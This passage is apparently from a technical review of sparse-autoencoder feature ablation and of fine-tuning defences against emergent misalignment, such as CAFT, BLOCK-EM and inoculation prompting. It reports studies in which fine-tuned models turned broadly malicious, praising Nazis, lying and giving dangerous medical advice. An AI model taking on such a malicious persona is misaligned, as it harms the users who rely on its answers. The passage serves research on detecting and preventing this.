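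Ablating this feature moves a female nurse from $(1, 1)$ to about $(-0.19, 0.64)$, which removes 36% of the profession component along with gender. If female nurses make up 30% of the data and other women 10%, the best direction is about $(0.76, 0.65)$ and the ablation leaves $(-0.08, 0.09)$, so almost none of her activation remains. Retraining the head could still help, because the same ablation leaves a woman who is not a nurse at about $(0.42, -0.49)$, far enough away for a new head to separate the two.

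Projecting out the true gender direction, $(1, 0)$, would leave $(0, 1)$ in both cases. But to find that direction, a developer needs examples in which gender and profession vary separately, and SHIFT is supposed to work without such disambiguating data.

Changing the SAE's size does not solve both problems, because merging is worst in small SAEs and absorption gets worse as SAEs grow. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso still detected some merging at 65,536 features. Matryoshka SAEs, which scored best on SCR, reduce absorption, but their inner sets of features behave like small SAEs and so merge more.

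Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, looked for both problems in SAEs for Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. They generated sentences with known labels for four concepts: voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. Most features predicted only one concept, but a simple classifier generally needed about ten features to reach its best performance on a concept. They then changed the activation of the best single feature for each concept. This often affected several concepts, even though the feature had seemed to track only one. They steered features rather than zeroing them, so the side effects of ablation may differ in size. Still, someone who reads only the passages that activate a feature could easily miss its other effects.

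### Whether another SAE would give the same ablation

An ablation also depends on which SAE the experimenter uses. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with about 131,000 features on the same part of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights. Only 30% of the features were shared across seeds.

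How similar two features' directions are might not predict how similar their effects are. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (November 2026), Li tested the effects directly on DINOv2 and SigLIP, two vision encoders (networks that turn images into vectors). Li trained five SAEs from different seeds in each of three settings, sampled 128 features from each SAE, and matched each feature to the one with the most similar direction in each of the other four SAEs in that setting. This gave 2,560 pairs per setting.

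Li then ablated the two features of a pair separately. If $\delta$ is the change that the first ablation makes to the encoder's output on an image and $\delta'$ is the change that the matched ablation makes, the error is

$$\varepsilon = \frac{\sum \lVert \delta' - \delta \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \delta \rVert^2},$$

summed over 500 images. Li counts the two ablations as nearly the same if $\varepsilon$ is at most 0.25. This is fairly lenient, since a matched ablation with the right effect at half the strength just passes.

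| Setting | Pairs that passed | Features that passed in all four other SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 12% | 8% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 41% | 33% |
| DINOv2, layer 11, half as many features | 70% | 58% |

No pair passed when Li shuffled the matches, so the passes are not due to chance. But at layer 6 of DINOv2, 208 of the 512 most closely aligned pairs failed, because two features can have similar directions and still be active on different parts of an image.

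Splitting does not explain most of the failures either. If the second SAE had merely split a feature into several, a combination of its features should reproduce the original ablation. But when Li fitted a weighted sum of all the second SAE's features, the number of passing pairs rose only from 304 to 345 at layer 6 and from 1,790 to 1,852 in the best setting.

SAE features may be somewhat more stable in language models. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and found that a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs on average. Features that almost never reappeared had little effect on the model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many of them. SHIFT selects features with large effects, so it probably selects mostly stable ones. However, Gerasimov and colleagues counted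 a feature as reappearing if its direction was similar enough, and Li's results show that a similar direction does not guarantee a similar ablation.

A feature therefore depends on both the model and one training run of the SAE, unlike a neuron or a layer, which is a fixed unit of the model. A list of 55 features to ablate is valid only for the SAEs that produced it. The biography classifier can still be corrected, because that only requires some set of features that covers gender. Karvonen and colleagues reached similar accuracy on that task with a different type of SAE.

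It does weaken any claim that a particular feature is where the model represents gender. Li sampled features at random and did not test a proxy cue, so we don't know whether features for a concept like gender carry over more often than 12% to 70% of the time. An experimenter could find out by repeating the selection and ablation with SAEs trained from different seeds and checking each corrected classifier on the balanced test set.

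## Ablating concepts during fine-tuning to prevent emergent misalignment

SHIFT ablates features after training. The main tests of ablation during training are on emergent misalignment, in which a language model fine-tuned (trained further) on one narrow harmful task starts giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects.

### Insecure code as an ambiguous training set

Jan Betley and colleagues reported emergent misalignment in 2025, after fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and did not mention it. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group, says that the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

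A second language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions, but 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that Betley and colleagues picked the eight afterwards because the results were interesting, so 6% is the better estimate. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but found it consistently in only two of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters.

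The training data fit two rules equally well: "write insecure code" and "act maliciously". Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, therefore treat the data as a case of spurious correlation. Writing insecure code is the intended cue, standing in for any specialised task, and malice is the proxy. Unlike profession and gender, both are properties of the model's behaviour rather than its input. Questions unrelated to code serve as a balanced test set because they don't call for insecure code, so any malice in the answers is evident.

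Gilligan-Lee and colleagues explain the spread to other subjects by treating a language model as a mixture of personas, or characters it can imitate. The probability of an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_{p} P(y \mid x, p)\, P(p \mid x),$$

where $P(p \mid x)$ is the share of persona $p$ on that prompt. Suppose that fine-tuning raises a malicious persona's share from almost zero to a fifth on every prompt, and that this persona answers harmfully nine times out of ten. About 18% of answers on any subject would then be harmful, although the training data covered only code.

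Betley and colleagues tested the idea with two control datasets.

| Dataset | User's request | Assistant's answer | Does malice explain the answer? | Broad misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure | Ordinary coding help | Insecure code, no warning | Yes | Yes |
| Secure | The same | Secure code | No | No |
| Educational | Insecure code for a legitimate purpose | The same insecure code | There is no need for it | No |

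The educational dataset contains the same code as the insecure dataset, so learning to write that code cannot by itself cause the broad misalignment. Betley and colleagues suggested that the request in the educational dataset prevents the misalignment because it lets a model explain the answers without assuming bad intentions. According to *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), models trained on the educational data still write insecure code about as often as those trained on the insecure data.

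Later experiments found some misalignment in this control too. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the educational data and found almost no misalignment on the usual questions. When the same questions included phrases resembling the training requests, such as a note that the task was for a class, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. With GPT-4o, the figure was only 0.3%.

The contrast between the insecure and educational data disappeared in a smaller model. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on each dataset. The model gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time after training on the insecure data and 4.5% to 8.0% of the time after training on the educational data. The first training step did move the model slightly further towards misaligned answers when the data were insecure, but this difference was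 about 7% of the shift that both datasets produced.

The obvious remedy is to mix disambiguating data into the training set, in this case ordinary questions with harmless answers. Dubiński and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, misalignment on the usual questions stayed below 0.4%. But when they asked for the answers in the form of a Python string, 25.0% were misaligned, and the rate was still 22.3% when only 20% of the data was insecure code. The added examples had ruled out "act maliciously", but a third rule, "act maliciously when the prompt looks like code", still fitted all the training data. In the equation above, $P(p \mid x)$ now depended on $x$.

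### How concept ablation fine-tuning works

Helena Casademunt and colleagues, a group that includes Marks and Karvonen, proposed concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) in 2025. It has four steps:

1. Find candidate directions in the model's activations. These can be SAE features or principal components, the directions along which a set of activations varies most.
2. Interpret them and choose those that represent the unwanted concept.
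3. Fine-tune the model with the chosen directions projected out of its activations.
4. Remove the projection and evaluate the model without it.

The second step requires directions that a person can recognise, and some evidence suggests they exist. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes the SAE feature in GPT-4o that was most effective at steering the model towards misalignment. The passages that activated it most were quotations from morally questionable characters, so the paper calls it the "toxic persona" feature. An inspector could easily choose it after reading those passages.

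The third step uses the projection introduced earlier, which turns an activation $h$ into $h' = h - (h \cdot v)\,v$. With $v = (1, 0)$, the activation $(3, 4)$ becomes $(0, 4)$. If the first coordinate stands for malice and the second for skill at writing insecure code, the later layers receive no malice signal, however much the earlier layers produce.

The projection also changes what the earlier layers learn. Training adjusts them using the gradient of the loss, which tells them how a small change in $h$ would affect the loss. If the gradient at $h'$ is $g = (5, 2)$, the gradient that reaches $h$ is

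$$g - (g \cdot v)\,v = (0, 2).$$

No gradient flows along $v$, because changing the first coordinate can't affect anything after the projection. The model can lower its loss only through the second coordinate.

After training, the projection is removed, so the later layers receive the first coordinate again. CAFT relies on that coordinate still being close to 3. Training didn't reward raising it but didn't keep it fixed either, so a weight change that improves the second coordinate can move the first as a side effect. For example, the activation might end up at $(3.5, 7)$. Malice could also grow along a direction that was not ablated.

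Unlike SHIFT, which leaves its ablations in place permanently, CAFT removes the projection after fine-tuning, so the finished model can still use the ablated concepts. This is an advantage for a general-purpose model, which may need its representation of malice, for instance to recognise a scam.

### Reported results

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues list results for a 32-billion-parameter coding model as a comparison for their own method, GRASP, which works on gradients instead of activations. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers to general questions, excluding incoherent ones, and the percentage of coding tasks on which the model wrote insecure code, which counts as success here.

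| Training | Misaligned answers | Success on the task |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | – | 39.9 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.0 | 93.9 |
| CAFT with principal components | 0.5 | 84.8 |
| CAFT with SAE features | 2.4 | 87.3 |

The model kept 83% of the gain from ordinary fine-tuning over the 39.9% starting point when the ablated directions were principal components, and 88% when they were SAE features. However, ablating SAE features removed only 40% of the misalignment, while ablating principal components removed almost 90%. SAE features therefore performed poorly on this task, in which a person chose the directions. Feature splitting could be the reason, since ablating a few features would leave some of the malice in place if it were spread over many.

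Other papers describe a larger effect. In *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) say that CAFT with principal components reduced misalignment roughly tenfold on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and about sixfold on Mistral-Small-24B. The table's figures give a factor of eight for the Qwen model.

The most likely explanation is that Gilligan-Lee and colleagues trained the uncorrected model themselves and copied the CAFT figures from the original paper, since they scored their own models by two methods but give only one score for CAFT. The ratio would then compare models from different experiments. Betley and colleagues reported 4.7% misalignment for the same coding model, which is 9.4 times 0.5%, or close to tenfold.

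Small counts make any such ratio unstable. In a sample of 800 answers, 0.5% is four answers, so two more would change the factor from eight to about five, and two fewer would change it to 16. The scoring method matters even more, since including incoherent answers raises the uncorrected model's misalignment from 4.0% to 59.1%.

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues also ran their own CAFT-style ablation on two other datasets, using a model with 1.5 billion parameters. They took the direction to ablate from the weight changes of an ordinary fine-tuned model, without anyone interpreting it. On bad medical advice, the ablation halved misalignment on general questions, from 2.7% to 1.3%, and the model followed the style of the training data slightly better than it did without the ablation. The ablation had little effect on financial advice from mostly right-leaning Reddit posts. Fine-tuning on these posts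 had raised the share of right-leaning answers on other political topics from 33.6% to 47.3%, and the ablation lowered it to 45.9%, reversing about a tenth of the rise.

As with SHIFT, a much simpler method, early stopping, is a strong competitor. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models throughout training and looked for the last copy with no significant misalignment. On average, that copy had already learned 93% of the task. In DeepSeek-V3.1, misalignment appeared after step 8 of 40, when the model had learned between 93% and 100% of the task. Early stopping needs no access to activations and no interpretation. Schreiber and Goldstein acknowledge that CAFT offers a better balance of safety and task performance on the two models where Casademunt and colleagues tried it, but say that it needs SAEs and human judgement for each new model.

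### Malice as the easier way to lower the loss

Drake and Eberstadt attribute CAFT's success to how training searches for solutions. They build on earlier work by Anna Soligo and colleagues, who describe broad misalignment as the solution with the lower loss. A model could learn a narrow solution by building new machinery only for writing insecure code. But it already has a malicious persona that is somewhat able to write such code, and strengthening that persona takes less change than building something new. If the persona is unavailable during training, the model has to learn the narrow solution.

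To test this, Drake and Eberstadt compared full fine-tuning, which can change every weight freely, with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and adds a small trainable change to each weight matrix. The *rank* of that change is the number of independent directions it can use, so a low rank limits the new mechanisms that fine-tuning can add. If the explanation is right, misalignment should be worst at low ranks.

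In Qwen2.5-32B, misaligned answers fell from 10.4% at rank 1 to 5.1% at rank 32 and 1.3% at rank 64, and full fine-tuning on the same data produced 0.3%. Models with 7 and 14 billion parameters showed no trend across ranks, since misalignment was at most about 2% at every rank.

They also directly measured how the loss changed as they moved the model's activations along a persona direction, defined as the average activation on misaligned answers minus the average on aligned ones. At the start of training, the loss on insecure code had a slope of -0.52 along this direction, compared with about zero along a random one. After full fine-tuning, the slope along the persona direction was only -0.004, as one would expect if the model no longer needed the persona.

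The slope is weaker evidence than it looks, because it was -0.37 on *secure* code, 71% of the value for insecure code. Most of the benefit is therefore unrelated to writing flawed code. The persona direction may partly represent something harmless, such as giving an answer without explaining it.

Other evidence for this account is mixed. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules to find a solution that fitted the narrow data equally well but behaved better in general, and found no strong examples. This is consistent with the idea that the narrow solution is hard to reach. Schreiber and Goldstein's results fit the account less well. They saw misalignment after the model had nearly finished learning the task, but if the persona were the quick way to learn it, misalignment should appear while the loss is falling fastest.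 However, they tested only for statistically significant misalignment, so they could have missed a small early rise.

GPT-4o is also hard to explain, because full fine-tuning on insecure code did make it misaligned. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that insecure code is "closer" to general malice in GPT-4o than in Qwen. They cannot measure that distance, so their explanation does not yet predict which models are at risk.

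Their most direct test was an ablation like CAFT's. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code with rank-32 LoRA, projected out the persona direction during training, and removed the projection for evaluation. Misaligned answers fell from 4.75% to 1.6%. Projecting out a random direction of matched size left them at 4.4%, so the effect depends on which direction is removed. The experiment used a single training run.

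Drake and Eberstadt report that the model wrote insecure code 8.0% of the time under the targeted ablation, 10.4% under the random ablation and, in another experiment, 27.8% with no ablation. They conclude from the first two figures that the model kept its narrow skill, but unless the two experiments measured the skill differently, ablating any direction removed most of it. The educational framing, which they say removes the need for a malicious persona, lowered misalignment in the same setting from 4.75% to zero and insecure code from 27.8% to 9.7%.

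### When the task itself is harmful advice

Unlike insecure code, bad medical advice contains openly harmful statements. Full fine-tuning on it made about 22% of Qwen2.5-32B's answers to general questions misaligned. Drake and Eberstadt warn that removing the persona can backfire on openly harmful data. When they steered a 7-billion-parameter model away from the persona direction during training, misalignment rose from 24.2% to 49.7%. Steering with random directions lowered it slightly.

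The difference between steering and projection probably explains the result. Steering subtracts a fixed amount, so the gradient still passes through in full. For example, subtracting 4 from the first coordinate turns $(3, 4)$ into $(-1, 4)$. If a first coordinate of 3 helps with the task, the earlier layers can learn to produce 7, which leaves 3 after the subtraction. Once the steering stops, the model is left with $(7, 4)$. Under projection, producing more malice during training has no effect, so training doesn't push the model to compensate.

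By the same reasoning, steering the model *towards* malice during training might reduce its need to learn malice. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg et al., 2025) compared five defences, including this one. The best overall was to mix in general training examples, selected by how much aligned and misaligned models differed in predicting them.

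Nadaf tested projection on harmful advice in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. To find the directions, he had the model read identical answers after two instructions, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as cautious. The differences in activation gave a four-dimensional subspace. This method needs neither an SAE nor an already misaligned model, but someone still has to specify recklessness as the target.

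Projecting the subspace out during fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%. Projecting out a random subspace of the same dimension left them at 27.5%, but that subspace probably carried a smaller share of the model's activity, so the control does not rule out general damage to the model as the cause of the drop. Projecting the original subspace out of an already fine-tuned model removed only 36% of the misalignment.

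Nadaf also tried leaving the activations unchanged and instead preventing two kinds of weight matrix from learning to write into the subspace. This barely changed misalignment, which was 26.6% with the restriction and 26.7% without it. One possible reason is that the model already produces some activity in the subspace, and the restriction didn't stop later layers from learning to use it.

The projection that gave the perfect score also stopped the model from giving the bad advice it was trained to give, and its score for following the training data fell from 0.902 to 0.000. Nadaf notes that this second score comes from the same alignment ratings as the misalignment rate, so it was bound to fall if every answer improved. A model trained on harmless data kept a full score under the same projection, but Nadaf does not count that as independent evidence either.

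Nadaf suggests that reckless advice on one subject may itself be a form of general recklessness, in which case a model without general recklessness can't learn to give that advice. He did not run the measurement that would distinguish this from a wider loss of the ability to represent a bad character. In the biographies, a person could remove gender and keep profession because they are separate properties. If Nadaf's suggestion is right, the supposed intended cue, reckless advice on one subject, is an instance of the proxy, general recklessness, and no choice of direction can remove all of the proxy and leave the task intact.

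### Whether the directions are specific to misalignment

An ablation might reduce misalignment merely by disturbing the model, which is why the random controls matter. In *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (June 2026), Syed ran such controls on small models from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Ministral families. He fine-tuned each model on insecure code and took the average difference in activations between the fine-tuned and original models. He then subtracted that direction while the fine-tuned model answered 115 prompts.

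Syed counted a direction as specific only if every control direction of the same size had less than half its effect. The controls included a random direction and one at right angles to the direction being tested.

| Model | Affected answers before steering (of 115) | After steering | Specific? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 70 | 32 | Yes |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 83 | 32 | Yes |
| Ministral-3-3B | 55 | 17 | Yes |
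| Gemma-2-2B | 49 | 28 | Borderline |

An answer counts as "affected" in this table if it contains code or refers to insecure programming when the question did not call for it, even if the answer is harmless. Drake and Eberstadt treat answering in code as part of the narrow skill, not as misalignment, so Syed's directions may carry the intended cue rather than the proxy. The models are also far smaller than those in which Schreiber and Goldstein found consistent misalignment. The results show that one direction can have a specific effect on what a model learned from insecure code, but they provide little evidence about malice.

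Drake and Eberstadt's ablation of a finished model is more relevant. They took a model trained on bad medical advice and removed its own persona direction at a band of layers, which lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 21.4% to 9.8%. Removing a random direction left the rate at about 22%, and removing the persona direction derived from insecure code did not help either.

Syed also translated directions from one model family to another by fitting a linear map between their activations. Some had large effects. For instance, Qwen's direction cut the affected answers in Llama from 79 to 33. But all six translated directions that worked failed at least one control, so much of their effect could come from disturbing the model in general. Someone using CAFT on a new model should therefore expect to search for the directions again.

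It is less clear whether each new dataset needs its own search. Nadaf compared three models trained on medical, financial and sports advice, and found that their activations had shifted in nearly the same direction, with a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for random changes. Drake and Eberstadt used the same three kinds of advice and found much less in common. They first rescaled the activations so that directions with large natural variation would not dominate, which lowered the similarity between the financial and sports directions from 0.57 to 0.04.

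## Penalising misalignment features during fine-tuning

Projection removes a direction from the activations, and in Nadaf's experiment the model lost both the broad misalignment and the bad advice it was supposed to learn. A gentler option is to leave the features in place and penalise the model only when fine-tuning strengthens the harmful ones. *BLOCK-EM* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026, ICML) applied this penalty to 20 SAE features. After one pass through the training data, the penalty had prevented most of the misalignment and the model had still learned the task, but the misalignment came back with longer training.

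### Finding features that induce and repair misalignment

In CAFT, a person interprets the candidate directions and picks the harmful ones. BLOCK-EM selects features by their effect on the model's behaviour, so nobody has to interpret them. This selection requires both the base model and a copy that ordinary fine-tuning has already made misaligned.

The base model in the main experiments was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers. Fine-tuning it for one pass through a dataset of bad financial advice produced the misaligned copy. An existing SAE split the output of layer 20 into about 131,000 features. Feature selection had three stages, all using the same 44 prompts, which were meant to provoke deception and other harmful behaviour.

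1. **Compare the two models.** For each feature $k$, Ustaomeroglu and Qu computed the change in its average activation, $\Delta_k = \bar z_k^{\,\text{mis}} - \bar z_k^{\,\text{base}}$. They kept the 250 features that rose most and the 250 that fell most.
2. **Test each feature by steering.** They pushed the base model along the feature's direction to see whether misalignment appeared (induction), and pushed the misaligned model the opposite way to see whether it went away (repair). They kept up to 40 features from each group of 250.
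3. **Rank the survivors under a quality limit.** They tried a range of steering strengths for each feature, found the strongest push that left no more than 10% of answers incoherent, and ranked the features by their effects at that strength.

The steering test is needed because a feature can shift during fine-tuning for reasons unrelated to malice, such as a change of tone. Steering adds a multiple of the feature's direction $\hat d_k$ to the activation of every token:

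$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\, s\, \hat d_k,$$

where $s$ is the typical length of an activation at that layer, here 14.9. Suppose that steering raises misaligned answers in the base model from 0% to 10%, and that the opposite push lowers them in the misaligned model from 40% to 25%. The feature's score is the sum of the two effects, 25 points. If a feature fell during the harmful fine-tuning, the directions of the two pushes are reversed.

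The quality limit excludes features that reduce misalignment only by turning the answers into nonsense. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) applies the same 10% limit to steering tests on four models, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. To choose the main set of 20 features, Ustaomeroglu and Qu dropped any feature that could not both induce and repair misalignment, then ranked the rest only by how well they repaired it. They found no meaningful difference between this rule and the summed score.

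Using three stages keeps the number of answers manageable. At one answer per prompt, the second stage requires 44,000 answers and the third requires up to about 106,000. Running the third stage on all 131,000 features would require more than 170 million.

However, induction is a fairly crude test. In the second stage, Ustaomeroglu and Qu used $\alpha = 0.7$, which adds a vector 70% as long as a typical activation. This shows what a feature can do when it is strongly amplified, but fine-tuning may never strengthen it that much.

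### A penalty on one direction of change

During fine-tuning, BLOCK-EM runs the current model and a frozen copy of the base model on the same text and compares their feature activations. Let $K^+$ be the selected features that rose in the misaligned model and $K^-$ those that fell. The penalty is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{block}} = \mathbb{E}_{x,t}\Big[\sum_{k\in K^+}\max\big(0,\, z_k - z_k^{\text{base}}\big)^2 + \sum_{k\in K^-}\max\big(0,\, z_k^{\text{base}} - z_k\big)^2\Big],$$

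averaged over the tokens $t$ of the answers in the training data.

Suppose a feature in $K^+$ has an activation of 0.2 in the base model and 0.5 in the current one. The penalty is $(0.5 - 0.2)^2 = 0.09$. If the current activation is 0.1, there is no penalty, because the feature has moved away from misalignment. For a feature in $K^-$ with the same base activation, the penalty is zero at a current activation of 0.5 and 0.01 at 0.1.

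Fine-tuning minimises the ordinary loss plus $\lambda$ times this penalty. The weight $\lambda$ is in the thousands because squaring a small excess makes it tiny. An excess of 0.01 on one feature at every token gives a penalty of only 0.0001, which adds 0.1 to the loss when $\lambda = 1{,}000$.

The penalty works more like a spring than a wall. If the ordinary loss would fall at a rate $g$ as the activation rises, training settles where the two forces balance:

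$$z_k - z_k^{\text{base}} = \frac{g}{2\lambda}.$$

Making $\lambda$ ten times larger therefore makes the excess ten times smaller, but never zero.

Unlike CAFT, BLOCK-EM lets later layers receive each feature at its normal level throughout training. The model can keep using the feature as before, and there is no projection to remove afterwards.

### Results on bad advice

Each training set had 5,900 examples from one domain, such as bad advice on finance, health or law, or code with security flaws. Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained the model for one pass with LoRA, then tested it on 29 general prompts that they had not used to select features. Two language models graded the severity of each answer from 1 to 5, and an answer graded 4 or 5 counted as misaligned. The model succeeded at the task if it gave bad advice in the training domain.

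| Training data | Penalty strength $\lambda$ | Misaligned answers | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 0 | 40% | – |
| Finance | 1,000 | 21% | Negligible incoherence |
| Finance | 100,000 | 2.8% | 12% of answers incoherent |
| Finance, later layers frozen | 0, then up to 50,000 | 38%, falling to 3% | Incoherence near its starting level |
| Average of six domains | 13,000 | 93% fewer than at $\lambda = 0$ | Incoherence up 2.7 points, task success down 4.1% |

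At $\lambda = 100{,}000$, some answers may have stopped counting as misaligned only because they became incoherent. Counting every incoherent answer as misaligned would raise the total to 14.8%, still far below 40%. Small differences mean little because each of the 29 prompts accounts for 3.4 percentage points.

Freezing layers 21 to 32 avoided most of the incoherence without reducing success on the task. The penalty applies at layer 20, so its gradient reaches only that layer and those before it. If the later layers are trained, only the ordinary loss updates them, and they can adapt to whatever the penalty suppresses.

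The six-domain result used the same 20 features, selected from the finance model, in every domain. Features selected from a health model also worked on finance. A developer could therefore select features with one harmful dataset and use them when fine-tuning on another. Repeating the whole procedure, including the search for features, also substantially reduced misalignment in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

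These results are evidence against a strong reading of Nadaf's suggestion that reckless advice on one subject is inseparable from general recklessness. Llama learned to give bad financial advice with little sign of general misalignment, at least after one pass of training. The penalty may have allowed Llama to learn the task because it covers only 20 features at one layer, whereas Nadaf removed a whole subspace at several layers.

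Ustaomeroglu and Qu also tried larger sets of features. For the best set, which had 42, they report in different places that misalignment falls by 95.1%, 97% or 97.7%, and that success on the task rises by 24.65% or 40.37%. The large reduction in misalignment is plausible, but the improvement on the task needs an explanation, since the penalty doesn't help the model learn to give bad advice.

Measuring coherence and task success can miss other side effects. Nadaf used a different constraint to stop fine-tuning from changing weights along a set of directions that misaligned models share. This slightly reduced the model's preference for misaligned answers, but the model's score for portraying a competent bad character on request fell from 9.31 to 3.50. With the same constraint on random directions, the score was 9.56. Ustaomeroglu and Qu do not report an equivalent test, so BLOCK-EM might also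 make a model worse at portraying such characters.

### Whether the choice of features matters

Penalising 20 random features did not reduce misalignment. Many of them were probably inactive, so this control has the same weakness as the random ablations in SHIFT.

A better control penalised the 20 features whose activations had changed most between the two models, selected without the steering tests. These features were certainly active, but penalising them gave only part of the reduction. Evidently, many of the changes in the misaligned model accompany misalignment without controlling it, which is the problem the steering tests address.

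The direction of the penalty also matters. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu kept the same 20 features but shuffled them between $K^+$ and $K^-$, the penalty became much less effective. Penalising only the rising features or only the falling ones was also less effective than penalising both.

The reduction in misalignment seems to depend on penalising enough features at once rather than on any single feature. Misalignment fell as the number of penalised features grew from 1 to 20, with a sharp drop at about 13. Ustaomeroglu and Qu tested whether the three features added between 10 and 13 caused that drop by penalising only those three, which had little effect.

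They then built 15 sets of features from different misaligned models and selection rules. The number of features and the strength of the penalty mattered much more than the source of the set. Larger sets worked best with a weaker penalty, since a strong one could destabilise training. Applying the penalty at the last layer was much less effective. This may be partly because the SAE for that layer came from the base version of Llama instead of the instruction-tuned one.

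### Comparison with other defences

Ustaomeroglu and Qu compared BLOCK-EM with four other defences:

- *Inoculation prompting* adds an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the bad behaviour, and leaves it out when the model is in use. The model can attribute the bad answers to the instruction, so it has less reason to change its default behaviour.
- *Preventative steering* steers the model towards misalignment during training, as in Kaczér and colleagues' tests.
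- *Test-time steering* leaves training alone and pushes the finished model away from misalignment whenever it answers.
- *KL regularisation* penalises the model for giving words different probabilities from those the base model gives them.

BLOCK-EM reduced misalignment more than any of the four other methods at similar task performance. The reason is clearest for KL regularisation, which penalises the model for departing from the base model's answers. The base model gives good financial advice, so this penalty works directly against learning to give bad advice. BLOCK-EM lets the answers change and restricts only how the model produces them.

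The comparison left out two strong alternatives: mixing in general examples, which did best in those tests, and early stopping, which is especially relevant because this method fails when training continues. But early stopping may work less well on bad advice than on insecure code. When Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned models on medical data, early stopping prevented a spread to general untruthfulness in only 67% of cases. They also found misalignment harder to separate from the task when the two were close in meaning.

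Inoculation prompting remains the most important alternative in practice because it needs no access to activations. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) calls it the leading defence against emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a reduction in misalignment from about 20% to about 3% on GPT-4.1-mini, and Dubiński and colleagues cite reductions of 75% to 90% during reinforcement learning.

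Newer methods have not clearly replaced inoculation prompting. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) moves the inoculation to an earlier stage of training. This lowered general misalignment from 0.41 to 0.17, about as much as inoculation prompting did, but inoculation prompting did better on prompts from the training domain. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports better results from mixing a model's self-reports into the training data, and finds that this method and inoculation prompting reduce largely different aspects of misalignment.

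The main weakness of inoculation prompting is that the misalignment can return if someone uses the training instruction, or a similar one, again. Dubiński and colleagues cite a small experiment in which the instructions that best prevented misalignment were also the strongest triggers for it. BLOCK-EM adds no instruction that could become a trigger, but a model could still learn to misbehave only on prompts that resemble its training data. Ustaomeroglu and Qu evaluated their models on general prompts, which would not reveal this.

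### Why misalignment returns with longer training

When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for more than one pass, misalignment gradually returned, even with a strong penalty. They closely examined one model trained on the finance data for two passes at $\lambda = 3{,}000$. About 32% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 40% after one pass without any penalty.

They consider three explanations, which could all be partly true:

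- **Feature drift:** fine-tuning changes what the SAE features represent, so the penalty no longer acts on the right thing.
- **Incomplete coverage:** layer 20 can carry misalignment along directions outside the 20 features, and training eventually finds them.
- **Later layers:** the layers after 20, which the penalty does not reach, learn to recover the behaviour.

Later layers are the easiest to test. Ustaomeroglu and Qu froze layers 21 to 32 and trained for longer, and misalignment still returned, so its return does not depend on changes in those layers.

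They also tried *activation patching*, which replaces part of one model's activations with another's. Each time the misaligned model generated a token, they replaced its layer-20 activation with the base model's activation on the same text. Misaligned answers fell to zero, no answers were incoherent, and only 2% were refusals. The later layers kept their fine-tuned weights, so those weights were not enough to cause misalignment without the misaligned model's layer-20 activations.

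However, patching replaces the entire activation, so it cannot show which features carry that signal. The result is equally consistent with feature drift and incomplete coverage.

**Incomplete coverage** would naturally produce a delayed return. Suppose that a harmful persona responds to the signal $s = z_1 + 0.5 z_2$, and that training starts to raise both activations because a larger $s$ lowers the loss. Each activation grows in proportion to its weight in $s$, so $s$ grows at a rate proportional to $1^2 + 0.5^2 = 1.25$. If a penalty holds $z_1$ fixed, the rate falls to 0.25. Misalignment then takes five times as long to reach the same level, and a short experiment might make it look as if the penalty had prevented it. (A real model has many more routes, and their relative importance can change during training.)

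Ustaomeroglu and Qu looked for these other routes by repeating their feature selection on the model whose misalignment had returned. The 20 best features they found averaged 14 points on the induce-and-repair score, compared with 24 for the original set. They then trained with a larger set of 100 features, drawn from both searches, and misalignment stayed lower at every stage of training.

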